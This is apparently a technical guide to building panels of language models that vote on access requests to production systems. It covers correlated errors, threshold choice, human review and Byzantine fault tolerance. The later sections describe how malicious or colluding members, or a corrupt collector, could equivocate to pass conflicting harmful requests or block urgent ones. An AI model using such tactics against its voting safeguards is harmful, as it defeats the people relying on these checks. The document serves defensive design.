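Weights are also hard to estimate for good members. Three mistakes on 250 requests give a weight of 4.4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.3 to 6.0. A member with no mistakes would have infinite weight and would decide every request alone. Equal weights are safer if the members are similarly accurate or the calibration set is small. With more data, the designer can account for overlapping errors by searching for the weights that give the most correct decisions on the calibration set. *Best-of-∞* (2025) does this with mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method, for models that each answer many times. Weights found this way also need testing on separate cases.

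### Voting within families first

If three of seven members come from the same family, a mistake they share gets at least three votes. Two-stage voting reduces this advantage by combining each family's votes into one answer before the families vote.

Bugaud (2026) tested this in *Hidden Clones* with 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, with five models from the Qwen2.5 family. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the average error correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Both stages of the vote used log-odds weights. Bugaud also tried a softer correction that keeps a single vote but lowers the weights of models from large families and raises the weights of models from accurate families.

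| Accuracy | VQAv2 | TextVQA (reading text in images) | GQA (reasoning about scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.29% | 82.88% | 64.25% |
| Weighted vote of all models | 86.70% | 85.87% | 64.02% |
| Two-stage family vote | 86.57% | 85.27% | 64.18% |
| Softer correction | 86.87% | 86.07% | 64.33% |

The two-stage family vote did worse than the ordinary weighted vote on two of the three tests. Bugaud emphasises its score of 18% to 26% on "misleading" questions, which are those that the best model gets right and the ordinary vote gets wrong. The ordinary vote scores 0% on these by definition. On VQAv2, they made up 2.5% of the test. The family vote gained 26 points on them but lost 1.5 points on the easy questions, which made up 48% of the test, and this loss outweighed the gain.

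According to Bugaud, family voting helps when errors overlap more within families than across them, every family is right more than half the time, and the families differ in size. It lowers accuracy when the largest family is also the best, as on TextVQA, where the Qwen2.5 models were best at reading text. A simpler method is to use only the best model from each family. The resulting panel of eight scored within 0.1 points of the full set of 17 models on VQAv2 and GQA, but 0.7 points lower on TextVQA.

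Suppose a federation of seven has families of three, two and two. A family approves if more than half its members do, so both members of a family of two must approve. The federation accepts a candidate if two families approve. If all three members of the large family approve, along with one member of each small family, a 5 of 7 rule accepts the candidate, but the family vote refuses it because only one family has approved. If instead two members of the large family and both members of one small family approve, the family vote accepts the candidate with only four approvals. It discards the vote of the large family's dissenting member, even though that member may have detected something the others missed.

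The following error rates assume that each member misjudges 20% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones. In the top half of the table, all errors are independent. In the bottom half, members of the same family always vote alike, but the families err independently.

| | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 3 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent members: false acceptances | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Independent members: false rejections | 3.3% | 14.8% | 17.8% |
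| Identical votes within families: false acceptances | 10.4% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| Identical votes within families: false rejections | 10.4% | 23.2% | 10.4% |

With independent members, 5 of 7 makes fewer errors of both kinds than the family vote, because the family vote discards information. If members of the same family always vote identically, 5 of 7 gives the large family a veto, since the two small families have only four votes between them. Compared with the family vote, this more than doubles false rejections but prevents some false acceptances. In this case, a 4 of 7 rule gives the same result as the family vote, because any two families have at least four votes.

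Real federations fall somewhere between these extremes, and it may not be possible to tell where from the models' brand names. Li and Hai found little sign that approve-or-reject errors overlap more within families, while Bugaud found a clear difference on image questions. The designer should use family voting only if the calibration table shows more overlap within families, and should group members by their measured errors if these don't match the brand names. A family matters for security even if its members' honest errors are unrelated, because one intrusion at the developer might reach all of them.

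### Checking that the members are separately built

Two members with different names may have the same underlying model. A company can fine-tune another company's open model and rename it, or run a service that passes requests on to someone else's model. The designer can first check what each developer discloses about its base model, any training on other models' outputs, and the company that runs the service. If the documentation leaves any of this out, the designer can ask, and can require in the contract that the provider announce any change of model.

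If the parameters of two models are public, the designer can compare them directly. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so the parameters of two separately trained models should be almost uncorrelated position by position. A fine-tuned copy usually stays close to its original. A shared vocabulary of text fragments is weaker evidence of a shared origin, because unrelated developers can use the same one. Comparing parameters also won't reveal that one model learned from another's answers.

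For closed models, the designer has to judge from behaviour whether two services run the same model. One test is to ask each service a few hundred times for something arbitrary, such as a name for an imaginary town, and compare how often each name appears. Two services that run the same model with the same settings should produce the same distribution, apart from chance. A hidden prompt or a different temperature can disguise the match, so different distributions don't prove that the models are different. If two services match far more closely than other pairs do, the designer should ask the providers why.

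Shared unusual mistakes are another clue. The designer can check whether two members give the same wrong answer more often than other pairs of similar accuracy do. This check would pick out the Google and Writer models, whose errors were almost identical. It needs questions with several possible wrong answers, so approve-or-reject votes are of little use.

A model can also change after it passes these tests. Kim reached the 30 models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different providers, and didn't fix or record which provider answered. The designer of a federation should fix the provider and model version where possible, log both with every vote, and repeat the tests when either changes. If two members turn out to be the same model, the designer should replace one, because otherwise a 5 of 7 rule can accept a candidate that only four different models approved.

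## Setting the threshold for honest mistakes

After choosing the members, the designer has to decide how many of them must approve a candidate. If members make only honest mistakes, the choice depends on how harmful false acceptances are compared with false rejections, because raising the threshold reduces the former and increases the latter.

### From one approval to unanimity

Economists studied this trade-off in companies long before anyone applied it to language models. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) describes organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. At one extreme is a hierarchy, where every level must approve a project, and at the other is a polyarchy, where any member can accept a project alone. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees, which can require any number of approvals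 in between.

A unanimity rule rejects most bad candidates but also many good ones, because any single member can block a candidate. If one approval is enough, almost every good candidate passes, but so does any bad one that a single member mistakenly approves.

A hierarchy and a unanimous committee accept the same projects, but the hierarchy can cost less because it stops at the first rejection. A federation can save money in the same way by asking its members one at a time. If five independent members each approve 25% of bad candidates and 80% of good ones, a unanimity rule needs an average of 1.3 votes to decide on a bad candidate and 3.4 to decide on a good one. However, good candidates wait longer for a decision because the members no longer vote at the same time.

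### Putting a price on the two errors

The designer can combine everything about costs into one number, the *cost ratio* κ:

κ = (share of bad candidates × cost of a false acceptance) / (share of good candidates × cost of a false rejection)

Suppose one access request in 20 is bad, so there are 19 good requests for each bad one. If a false acceptance does 19 times as much harm as a false rejection, κ is 1. If it does 76 times as much harm, κ is 4. The share of bad requests has to come from the requests the company actually receives, because the designer may have added bad cases to the calibration set.

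The expected loss of a q-of-n rule is then

loss = false rejection rate + κ × false acceptance rate,

where the first rate is a share of good candidates and the second a share of bad ones. A loss of 1 is what the company would suffer by refusing everything, and accepting everything would give a loss of κ. Li and Hai use this formula, and one of their examples has five members that approve good candidates with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.25. If the members' errors are independent, the results are:

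| Rule | False rejections | False acceptances | Loss at κ = 1 | Loss at κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.03% | 76.3% | 0.763 | 3.051 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 36.7% | 0.374 | 1.475 |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 10.4% | 0.161 | 0.472 |
| 4 of 5 | 26.3% | 1.6% | 0.278 | 0.325 |
| 5 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.1% | 0.673 | 0.676 |

The best rule is 3 of 5 at κ = 1 and 4 of 5 at κ = 4. Unanimity is a poor choice at both values because it rejects two thirds of good candidates to prevent false acceptances that are already rare under 4 of 5.

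A quicker way to find the best threshold is to compare κ with the likelihood ratio for each vote count. Raising the threshold from three to four changes the decision only for candidates with exactly three approvals. These are worth accepting if a good candidate is more than κ times as likely as a bad one to get that result. Each approval multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.8/0.25 = 3.2, and each rejection multiplies it by 0.2/0.75 = 0.267. Three approvals and two rejections give 2.3, four approvals and one rejection give 28, and five approvals give 336. So 4 of 5 is the best rule for any κ between 2.3 and 28, and unanimity is best between 28 and 336. Above 336, even unanimous approval isn't enough evidence, and the company would do better to refuse every request or have a person check each one.

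These ranges are wide, which helps because nobody knows exactly how much harm a false acceptance would do. If one request in 20 is bad, a designer who thinks a false acceptance is anywhere from 50 to 500 times as harmful as a false rejection should still choose 4 of 5. If some requests could do far more damage than others, it makes sense to sort them into classes and set a threshold for each, as He and Yu's software does.

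Sah and Stiglitz assumed independent members and proved that a simple majority is best if κ is 1 and members are as likely to reject a good candidate as to approve a bad one. They also proved that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the number required should grow by less than the number of members. In the example at κ = 4, the best rules are 4 of 5, 5 of 7 and 6 of 9, so the required share of approvals falls from 80% to 67%. If a designer adds members but keeps requiring a fixed share of approvals, such as 80%, the committee will therefore refuse too many good candidates.

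### How shared errors change the best threshold

Shared errors especially weaken a unanimity rule. If five members each approve 25% of bad candidates independently, the chance that all five approve a bad candidate is 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. Now suppose half the bad candidates are easy to recognise, and each member approves them with probability 0.05, while the other half are deceptive, and each member approves them with probability 0.45. Each member still approves 25% of bad candidates overall, but the chance that all five approve rises to about 0.45⁵/2, or nine in a thousand, because the members' mistakes are concentrated on the deceptive candidates.

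Li and Hai proved that in the one-factor model, where a common cause shifts every member's judgment, the false acceptance rate of a unanimity rule always rises with the correlation. By the same reasoning, a rule that needs only one approval accepts fewer good candidates as the correlation rises. As the latent correlation approaches 1, the threshold stops mattering because every rule gives the same decision as a single member would.

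The following figures are for the same five members with a latent correlation of 0.5, slightly below the average that Li and Hai measured between models from different families:

| Rule | False rejections | False acceptances | Loss at κ = 1 | Loss at κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 14.7% | 20.0% | 0.347 | 0.948 |
| 4 of 5 | 27.1% | 10.3% | 0.374 | 0.682 |
| 5 of 5 | 48.8% | 3.8% | 0.525 | 0.638 |

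Unanimity accepts nearly forty times as many bad candidates as it did with independent members, but at κ = 4 it is now the best of the rules. With independent members, four approvals out of five were 28 times as likely for a good candidate as for a bad one. They are now only 3.3 times as likely, which is too low to justify acceptance when κ = 4. Unanimity also blocks fewer good candidates than before, because members that make the same mistakes also agree more often when they are right. A designer who assumed independence would choose 4 of 5 and expect a loss of 0.325, but would get 0.682.

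### When unanimous approval is weaker evidence

In the one-factor model, five approvals are always stronger evidence than four if members' errors are equally correlated on good and bad candidates, but not always if the errors are more correlated on bad ones.

Suppose that 4% of bad requests come with a misleading document that makes all five members approve. On the remaining bad requests, each member approves independently with probability 0.219, which keeps each member's overall rate of approving bad requests at 25%. Errors on good requests are independent. A unanimous vote to approve is then 8 times as likely for a good request as for a bad one, while a 4–1 vote to approve is 48 times as likely. The 4–1 vote is stronger evidence because the single rejection shows that the request isn't one of those that mislead every member.

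If κ were 20, the best decision based on the count alone would be to accept a 4–1 vote and refuse a 5–0 vote. No q-of-n rule can do this, and a rule that did would let a member help a bad request through by voting against it. It is more sensible to send unanimous approvals of high-risk requests through a check that doesn't rely on the members' judgment.

The effect may be uncommon in practice. Li and Hai found that average latent correlations were almost the same on good and bad cases, though some pairs of models overlapped more on bad cases, especially when judging factual claims and common misconceptions. A designer can look for the effect in the calibration table by comparing how often good and bad requests received each number of approvals. Detecting it requires many bad requests, because unanimous approval of a bad request should be rare.

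### Testing the choice of threshold

Li and Hai tested this way of choosing a threshold on cases that were not used to choose it. They used half of the cases in each of four tasks to estimate how often models approved good and bad candidates and how much the models' errors overlapped. They then chose thresholds for panels of three to nine votes and measured the losses on the other half, at five values of κ from 0.25 to 4.

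| How they chose the threshold | Average loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Lowest expected loss, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Lowest expected loss, allowing for correlated errors | 50.77 |

Taking costs into account provided 82% of the improvement. Modelling the correlations reduced the loss by a further 1.73 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.33). The two methods picked different thresholds in 41% of cases, so their losses must often have been similar even when they disagreed. Panels made up of one model's repeated answers improved by only 2% over a simple majority, compared with 20% for the other panels. If the votes are nearly identical, changing the threshold rarely changes the result.

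The correlations matter more for estimating how large the loss will be. Predictions that allowed for them explained 97% of the variation in losses across panels, thresholds and costs, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independence.

All the losses are high. Ignoring the votes and always accepting or always refusing, whichever gives the lower loss at each κ, would score 75 on this scale, so even the best method removed only about a third of that loss. Many of the models were small and had to answer in one word, and stronger members should do better. The test also stopped at κ = 4, but a company protecting a production system might have a κ of 20 or more, where the result depends on a few rare false acceptances. If a rule accepts none of 250 bad calibration requests, its true false acceptance rate could still be as high as 1.2%, which would add 0.24 to the loss at κ = 20.

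For a fixed panel, the designer can skip modeling correlations and use the calibration table to count the false acceptances and false rejections at each threshold. These counts already include the effect of shared errors. A fitted model is more useful for comparing many possible panels, or for estimating events too rare to count.

### Good members often disagree

Independent members that are usually right will still disagree often, so a split vote is not necessarily a sign of trouble. If seven such members are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right on 96.7% of requests, yet at least one member dissents on 79% of them.

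Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often a panel will split clearly, with at least two votes on each side, in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. For the seven members above, this happens on 42% of requests. With 20 members that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel still splits on about 61% of questions. As a panel grows, both a correct majority and a split become almost certain.

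The accuracy p of each member determines whether a correct majority or a split becomes certain faster as the panel grows. Each added member multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly √(4p(1 − p)) and the chance of avoiding a split by roughly p. These factors are equal at p = 0.8. Below that accuracy, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority, starting at 14 members for p = 0.7 and at 6 for p = 0.6. This crossing point doesn't directly affect where to set q, because a split panel can still have a correct majority. Sasahara and colleagues offer it mainly as a guide for experiments on how to show disagreement to users.

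Their analysis of the margin is more useful here. If good and bad candidates are equally common and members are equally accurate on both, the odds that the majority is right are (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power of its lead in votes. For 14 members with p = 0.7, the majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6. An 8–6 vote is exactly as much evidence as a 2–0 vote. A narrow vote in a large panel is therefore a good reason for doubt, even though some dissent is normal.

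Too little dissent can also be a warning that members' errors are correlated. In simulations with 14 members and p = 0.7, Sasahara and colleagues found splits on 95% of questions when errors were independent, 82.5% with a latent correlation of 0.2, and 63% with a correlation of 0.5. The chance that all 14 members were wrong rose from one in 20 million to one in 2,000 and then to one in 66. They haven't tested this on real models, and a low split rate alone doesn't prove much, because members also agree on easy questions. But a collector can track the rate without knowing the right answers. If a federation that used to split on 40% of requests starts to split on 20%, the designer should find out whether the requests have become easier or two members now run on the same model.

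### What to do with a split vote

When a vote falls short of the threshold, the federation can abstain and leave things as they are. For an access request, abstaining has the same effect as refusing, since the account doesn't get its new permission. Abstaining differs from refusing only if it leads to a further step, such as a review by a person.

Whether a review is worthwhile depends on how its cost compares with the likely harm of deciding without it. The following table uses the same five independent members as before, with one bad request in 20 and a false acceptance 76 times as harmful as a false rejection (κ = 4). Amounts are in units of the harm from one false rejection.

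| Approvals | Chance that the request is bad | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5% | 74.1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 76.5% | 58.1 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 21.3% | 16.2 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.2% | 1.7 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.19% | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Suppose a review costs 0.2 and the reviewer is always right. The lowest-cost policy is then to review every request with one, two or three approvals, accept those with four or five, and refuse those with none. People would review 29% of all requests, and the average cost per request would fall from 0.31 under a plain 4-of-5 rule to 0.12. Most of this reduction comes from good requests with three approvals, which the plain rule refuses even though 98% of requests with three approvals are good.

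Human review is more worthwhile when members share errors. With a latent correlation of 0.5, the expected cost of accepting a unanimously approved request rises from 0.01 to 0.29, so at this review cost it would be worth having a person check even those requests. About half of the requests that no member approves would be good, so refusing them would cost about 0.5 each on average, and they would need review too. A person would then have to check every request, and the vote would save no work unless a review cost more than about 0.3.

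Real reviewers also make mistakes, and one who sees four approvals and one rejection may simply side with the majority. The system should probably show the reviewer the evidence and the dissenting member's reason before the vote count. Sasahara and colleagues similarly recommend keeping a minority's warning of a serious risk visible, even when a system presents a single reconciled answer.

### Auditing the point of disagreement

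A cheaper option is to find the step at which the members' reasoning diverged and check only that step. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system called AgentAuditor that does this with a further model as the auditor:

1. A program cuts each member's written reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps with similar meanings, so that the separate texts form a tree. Members share a branch for as long as their reasoning agrees.
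3. At each fork, the auditor reads the shared steps before it and the next few steps on each branch. It chooses the branch with the better facts, logic and assumptions.
4. The auditor repeats this at later forks until it reaches an answer. The system can also keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong.

An auditor may simply side with the larger group. Yang and colleagues therefore trained their auditor on forks where one branch led to the right answer and another to a wrong one, and balanced the examples so that a branch's popularity didn't predict whether it was right.

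AgentAuditor was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting in tests with three small Llama agents on three mathematics benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark. The difference was clearest on problems where a minority was right and the majority was wrong, which majority voting gets wrong by definition.

| | Majority vote | Judge model reading all the reasoning | AgentAuditor |
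|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, only a minority right | 0% | 6.7% | 65.4% |
| School mathematics, majority right | 100% | 89.6% | 97.3% |
| Competition mathematics, only a minority right | 0% | 72.7% | 81.8% |
| Competition mathematics, majority right | 100% | 83.3% | 91.7% |

The audit used 973 tokens (fragments of text) per problem, compared with 1,762 for the judge model, because the auditor reads only the steps around each fork. But the audit also overturned some correct majorities. On school mathematics, it is worth using if correct minorities are more than about 4% as common as correct majorities. The competition percentages seem to come from only 11 or 12 problems in each group, so they are much less certain.

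The gain shrank to 0.4 to 0.7 points with a stronger Qwen model, which left fewer mistakes to correct. The auditor normally came from the same model family as the agents, so it may share their weaknesses. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can do little if every agent follows the same wrong reasoning, and that its orderly procedure may lead people to trust the result too much. They advise adding outside checks or human oversight when the stakes are high.

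In a federation that guards a production system, the best use of an audit is to identify what the members disagree about. Suppose four members approve a request on the assumption that an account can't empty a table, and one rejects it on the assumption that the account can. A program can look up the permission. If no program can settle the question, the collector can send just that question to a person. The auditor shouldn't be able to turn a failed vote into an acceptance on its own, because one model's error would then be enough to let a bad request through.

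## Tolerating malicious members

A malicious member can pass every test on the calibration set, so designers look for a voting rule that works no matter what the malicious members do, as long as there are at most f of them, rather than trying to estimate their error rates.

A malicious member may lie, stay silent, coordinate with others or *equivocate*, which means sending conflicting votes on the same matter to different recipients. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes how to run a network service when an attacker controls some of its computers. It assumes that the attacker can also delay messages, but not forever, and can't forge digital signatures.

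The calculations below assume that every non-malicious member follows the rules and judges every candidate correctly. Real members also make shared mistakes, which call for a higher threshold. No threshold stops a malicious member from leaking what it reads, a limit Castro and Liskov acknowledge in their own system. Leaks matter in a federation because every member receives the full request and its evidence.

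### One trusted collector

Suppose that everyone trusts a single collector to count the votes. Only malicious members approve a bad candidate, so it gets at most f approvals, and the federation refuses it if

q > f.

Every correct member approves a good candidate, which gives it at least n − f approvals. It passes even if all the malicious members reject it or stay silent, as long as

q ≤ n − f.

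A threshold can meet both conditions only if f + 1 ≤ n − f, so the federation needs n ≥ 2f + 1 members. Tolerating one malicious member takes three members and a 2-of-3 rule, and tolerating two takes five members and a 3-of-5 rule. A federation of seven that must tolerate two can use any threshold from three to five. A malicious member gains nothing here by equivocating (sending conflicting votes), because both votes reach the same collector, which can discard them.

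The two conditions also give the number of malicious members that it takes to defeat each rule in a federation of seven:

| Rule | To pass a bad candidate | To block a good candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 of 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 |

If one approval is enough, a single malicious member can pass anything, however the other six vote. If approval must be unanimous, a single member can block anything just by going offline. Even in a system that can usually refuse requests safely, blocking an urgent request can do harm. For example, if an intruder has stolen an account and the company asks the federation to revoke the account's access, one silent member keeps the intruder logged in.

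The designer can also choose a rule that tolerates different numbers of malicious members when refusing bad candidates and when passing good ones. Tolerating s malicious members in the first case and t in the second requires n ≥ s + t + 1 members. For example, a 5 of 7 rule gives s = 4 and t = 2.

### Several collectors

An attacker might take over the collector itself. A company may also want a collector in each data centre so that work continues when one fails. Each collector must then decide from the votes that reach it.

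For a single bad candidate this makes little difference. If members sign their votes, a corrupt collector can't invent approvals, and a bad candidate can get at most f of them. The danger comes from two candidates that are each safe alone but not together. Suppose a company keeps a copy of a database in each of two data centres, and either copy can go offline for maintenance while the other keeps running. Engineers at both centres ask at the same moment to shut down their local copy. A correct member approves whichever request reaches it first and rejects the other.

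Under a 2-of-3 rule, one correct member may approve the first shutdown and the other may approve the second. The malicious member approves both, sending one vote to each collector. Each collector now has two valid approvals, so the whole database goes offline, even though no correct member misjudged the request it approved and nobody forged a vote.

To prevent this, any two quorums must have at least one correct member in common, because a correct member won't approve both requests. Two groups of q members have 2q places between them, but there are only n members to fill those places, so at least 2q − n members belong to both groups. All f malicious members could be in this overlap, so it has to be larger than f:

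2q − n > f.

The condition q ≤ n − f still applies, because the malicious members may stay silent. Putting the largest permitted threshold, n − f, into the first condition gives 2(n − f) − n > f, or n > 3f. The federation therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members.

A federation of four members with a 3 of 4 rule tolerates one malicious member (f = 1), because any two quorums share at least two members and at most one of those is malicious. A federation of seven with a 5 of 7 rule tolerates two (f = 2), because any two quorums share at least three members. A 4 of 7 rule tolerates three malicious members with a trusted collector, but it can't tolerate even one with several collectors, because two quorums of four may share only one member, and that member could be malicious.

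A company can avoid the larger number by sending all signed votes to one trusted gate that records which changes it has already let through. The gate then acts as the trusted collector, so 2f + 1 members are enough. DeVadoss and Artzt's proposal specifies 3f + 1 modules, but 2f + 1 would also be enough there if everyone can trust its central voter. However, an attacker who controls the gate can let changes through without any votes.

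### Signatures and deadlines

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport) showed that three processors cannot tolerate a faulty one among them if it gives the other two conflicting information. Engineers had generally assumed that three were enough. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the result as a story about an army, which gave Byzantine faults their name.

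A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent. Suppose there are two lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 tells him the commander said "retreat". One of the other two is lying, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. He has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 did receive the order to retreat, and by the same reasoning he has to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

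A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes the order he received to the other two and obeys the majority of the three versions he then has. If one lieutenant lies, the two true versions outvote his. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants have the same three versions and reach the same result. Lamport and colleagues prove that 3m + 1 generals are necessary and sufficient to tolerate m traitors. To show that 3m generals are too few, they have each of three generals simulate up to m of them. A method that worked for 3m generals would then also work for three, which is impossible.

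Signatures change this result because a lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants show them to each other, identify him as the traitor and follow the same default. This method works for any number of traitors, but it only makes the loyal generals act alike, and they could all carry out a bad order. Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision is clearly bad. But an access request may be dangerous however the members divide. To decide correctly by vote, a federation with f malicious members needs more correct members than malicious ones, so at least 2f + 1 in total. Pease and colleagues give the same number for systems with digital signatures.

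These savings also depend on deadlines. The generals' method assumes that every message arrives and that a recipient can notice when one is missing. In the database example, the two collectors could swap all their signed votes before acting, and would see that one member had approved both shutdowns. But if an attacker delays the messages between the data centres past the deadline, both shutdowns go ahead. Castro and Liskov point out that delaying a correct computer is generally easier than taking it over.

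They therefore use signatures but do not rely on deadlines for correctness, and their system still needs 3f + 1 computers. They argue that a recipient must be able to act after hearing from n − f members, since the other f may never answer. But those f may be correct and merely slow, in which case f of the members that did answer could be malicious. That leaves at least n − 2f correct answers, which must outnumber the f malicious ones, so n > 3f.

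Overlapping quorums prevent conflicting decisions, but they don't guarantee that the federation reaches one. With four members, the three correct ones might split 2–1 between the two shutdown requests, and if the malicious member stays silent, neither request gets three approvals. Castro and Liskov handle this by letting one computer, the *primary*, put the requests in order:

1. The primary gives each request a number and sends both to the other computers.
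2. The computers tell each other which request they received under that number. Each one continues once 2f + 1 of them, counting itself and the primary, have the same request.
3. They confirm this to each other in a further round, again with 2f + 1 confirmations, so that the order survives a change of primary.
4. Each computer carries out the request and replies. The user accepts a result after f + 1 identical replies, because at least one of them comes from a correct computer.

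If the primary appears to have failed, the others replace it. A file system that Castro and Liskov built this way ran 3% slower than a standard one with no copies. Since language models usually take seconds to judge a request, the extra messages would probably add little to a federation's delay.

A federation should use the method to agree on the order of requests and on a record of the signed votes. It can't treat its members as copies of one program, because the method requires correct computers to produce identical results from identical requests, and language models often don't.

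### Stored records and the 4f + 1 bound

Some federations may also need to store records, such as the current access policy, on several machines. An attacker who can restore an old policy may not need to corrupt a vote. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give an example with three servers, one of them malicious. All three store version A. An update to version B reaches the malicious server and one correct server, but the other correct server misses it. A reader then gets replies from the malicious server, which falsely reports that it has only version A, and from the server that missed the update, which really does have only version A. The reader accepts the outdated version. If the update removed a permission, the federation would keep granting it.

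*Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) calculates how many servers are needed to prevent this. In its protocol, a writer sends each new version to a quorum of servers, and a reader later reads from a quorum, possibly a different one. The number needed depends on whether the data are *self-verifying*, meaning that a reader can detect any change to them, for instance because the writer has signed each version and its version number.

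With self-verifying data, a malicious server can hide the new version but can't alter it. The reader chooses the latest version with a valid signature, so it needs to hear from only one correct server that has the new version. The overlap between the two quorums must therefore be larger than f, which leads to n > 3f, as it did for votes.

Without signatures, a malicious server can invent a version and give it a higher number. The reader should then believe only what at least f + 1 servers report, because f malicious servers can't produce that many reports by themselves. The overlap has to contain f + 1 correct servers in addition to as many as f malicious ones:

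2q − n ≥ 2f + 1.

Together with q ≤ n − f, this gives n ≥ 4f + 1. To tolerate one malicious server, the system needs five servers and quorums of four. Any two quorums then share at least three servers, and at least two of those are correct. With four servers and quorums of three, the overlap may contain only one correct server, and the reader can't distinguish its report from the malicious server's false report. Tolerating two malicious servers takes nine servers and quorums of seven.

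The requirement rises again, to 5f, if readers choose the most common version without knowing which failures to expect. Malkhi and Reiter considered this design because an attacker could use a list of the failures a system can survive to work out which ones it can't. A federation can avoid these increases by signing every vote and every record, which keeps the requirement at 3f + 1.

### A limit on faults, not independence

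These guarantees do not require members to fail independently, although people sometimes say they do, and Castro and Liskov write in their own paper, "We assume independent node failures." The proofs assume that at most f members are malicious and allow those members to coordinate as closely as they like. They never multiply one member's chance of failure by another's. He and Yu likewise note in a table of fault types that Byzantine participants may collude and that "no independence is assumed."

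Independence matters because it makes it more believable that the number of malicious members will stay within the limit. Suppose each of seven members has a 1% chance of being compromised by an attacker in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance that three or more members are compromised in the same year is about 1 in 29,000. If three of the members run on the same company's servers and are always compromised together, that chance rises to about 1 in 100, even though each member's own risk is still 1%. The proof that a 5 of 7 rule tolerates two malicious members is valid in both cases, but its assumption that at most two members are malicious is about 300 times more likely to be false in the second.

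Castro and Liskov list precautions to help the computers fail independently. Each computer should run different implementations of the service and the operating system, and should have its own root password and administrator. The blog post *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), which discusses their paper, explains that different implementations should keep a single software error from affecting more than a third of the computers. It adds that this doesn't always work, because developers tend to make similar mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's experiment had shown.

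The advice about passwords and administrators is easy to overlook when a federation's models come from different developers. The program that calls each model signs its votes, and the company will often run all seven programs itself. If one administrator holds all the signing keys, an intruder who steals that administrator's password controls all seven votes, however different the models are.

### Failure sets

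A single number f treats every group of f members as equally likely to be corrupt. The conference version of Malkhi and Reiter's *Byzantine Quorum Systems* reports the criticism that break-ins may not be independent. One attack may compromise all the servers in the same building, under the same management or with the same software. The paper therefore replaces f with a list of *failure sets*, called a fail-prone system. Each failure set is a group of members that one cause could corrupt together, and the paper assumes that at any time a single set on the list contains all the malicious members.

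With a trusted collector, the members outside any one failure set must be able to pass a good candidate. If a second failure set contained all of those members, it could pass a bad candidate by itself. A workable rule therefore exists only if no two failure sets together include every member. When this holds, one rule that always works is to accept a candidate unless a single failure set contains everyone who approved it.

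With several collectors, the members outside any one failure set form a quorum. Two such quorums share the members outside both failure sets, and these shared members must not all belong to a third. So no three failure sets may together include every member, and if records are unsigned, no four may.

| | If any f members may be malicious | f = 1 | f = 2 | With failure sets | Families needed if any one may fail |
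|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trusted collector | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 | No two include everyone | 3 |
| Several collectors, signed votes | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 7 | No three include everyone | 4 |
| Unsigned stored records | n ≥ 4f + 1 | 4 of 5 | 7 of 9 | No four include everyone | 5 |

Suppose an attacker could corrupt any one family in the federation of seven, whose members come from families of three, two and two. A trusted collector can use a safe rule because no two families include all seven members. A 4 of 7 rule works because the largest family has only three votes, too few to pass a bad candidate, and the other two families have four, enough to pass a good one. Requiring two of the three families to approve, by a majority within each, also works. A 5 of 7 rule doesn't, because the largest family can block every good candidate.

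With several collectors, no rule is safe, because the three families together include every member. Either small family might stop responding, so the large family and the remaining small one must be enough to approve a change. In the database example, the two small families may receive the two shutdown requests in opposite orders. If the large family is malicious, it can join each small family in approving the request that family received first, so that both shutdowns pass.

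Adding members to the three families wouldn't help. The federation needs a fourth family and a rule that three of the four must approve. Any two groups of three families share at least two families, and at most one of those is malicious. Within each family, more than half the members must approve, because otherwise two correct members of the same family could help pass conflicting requests. The fourth family can be a single model, for a total of eight members. Counting votes without regard to family would require ten members to tolerate any three malicious ones.

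He and Yu prove a related result about models that follow the rules but share a weakness. If one family has enough votes to meet the threshold, the chance of accepting a bad candidate is at least as high as the chance that something misleads the whole family. Adding copies of the model doesn't lower it.

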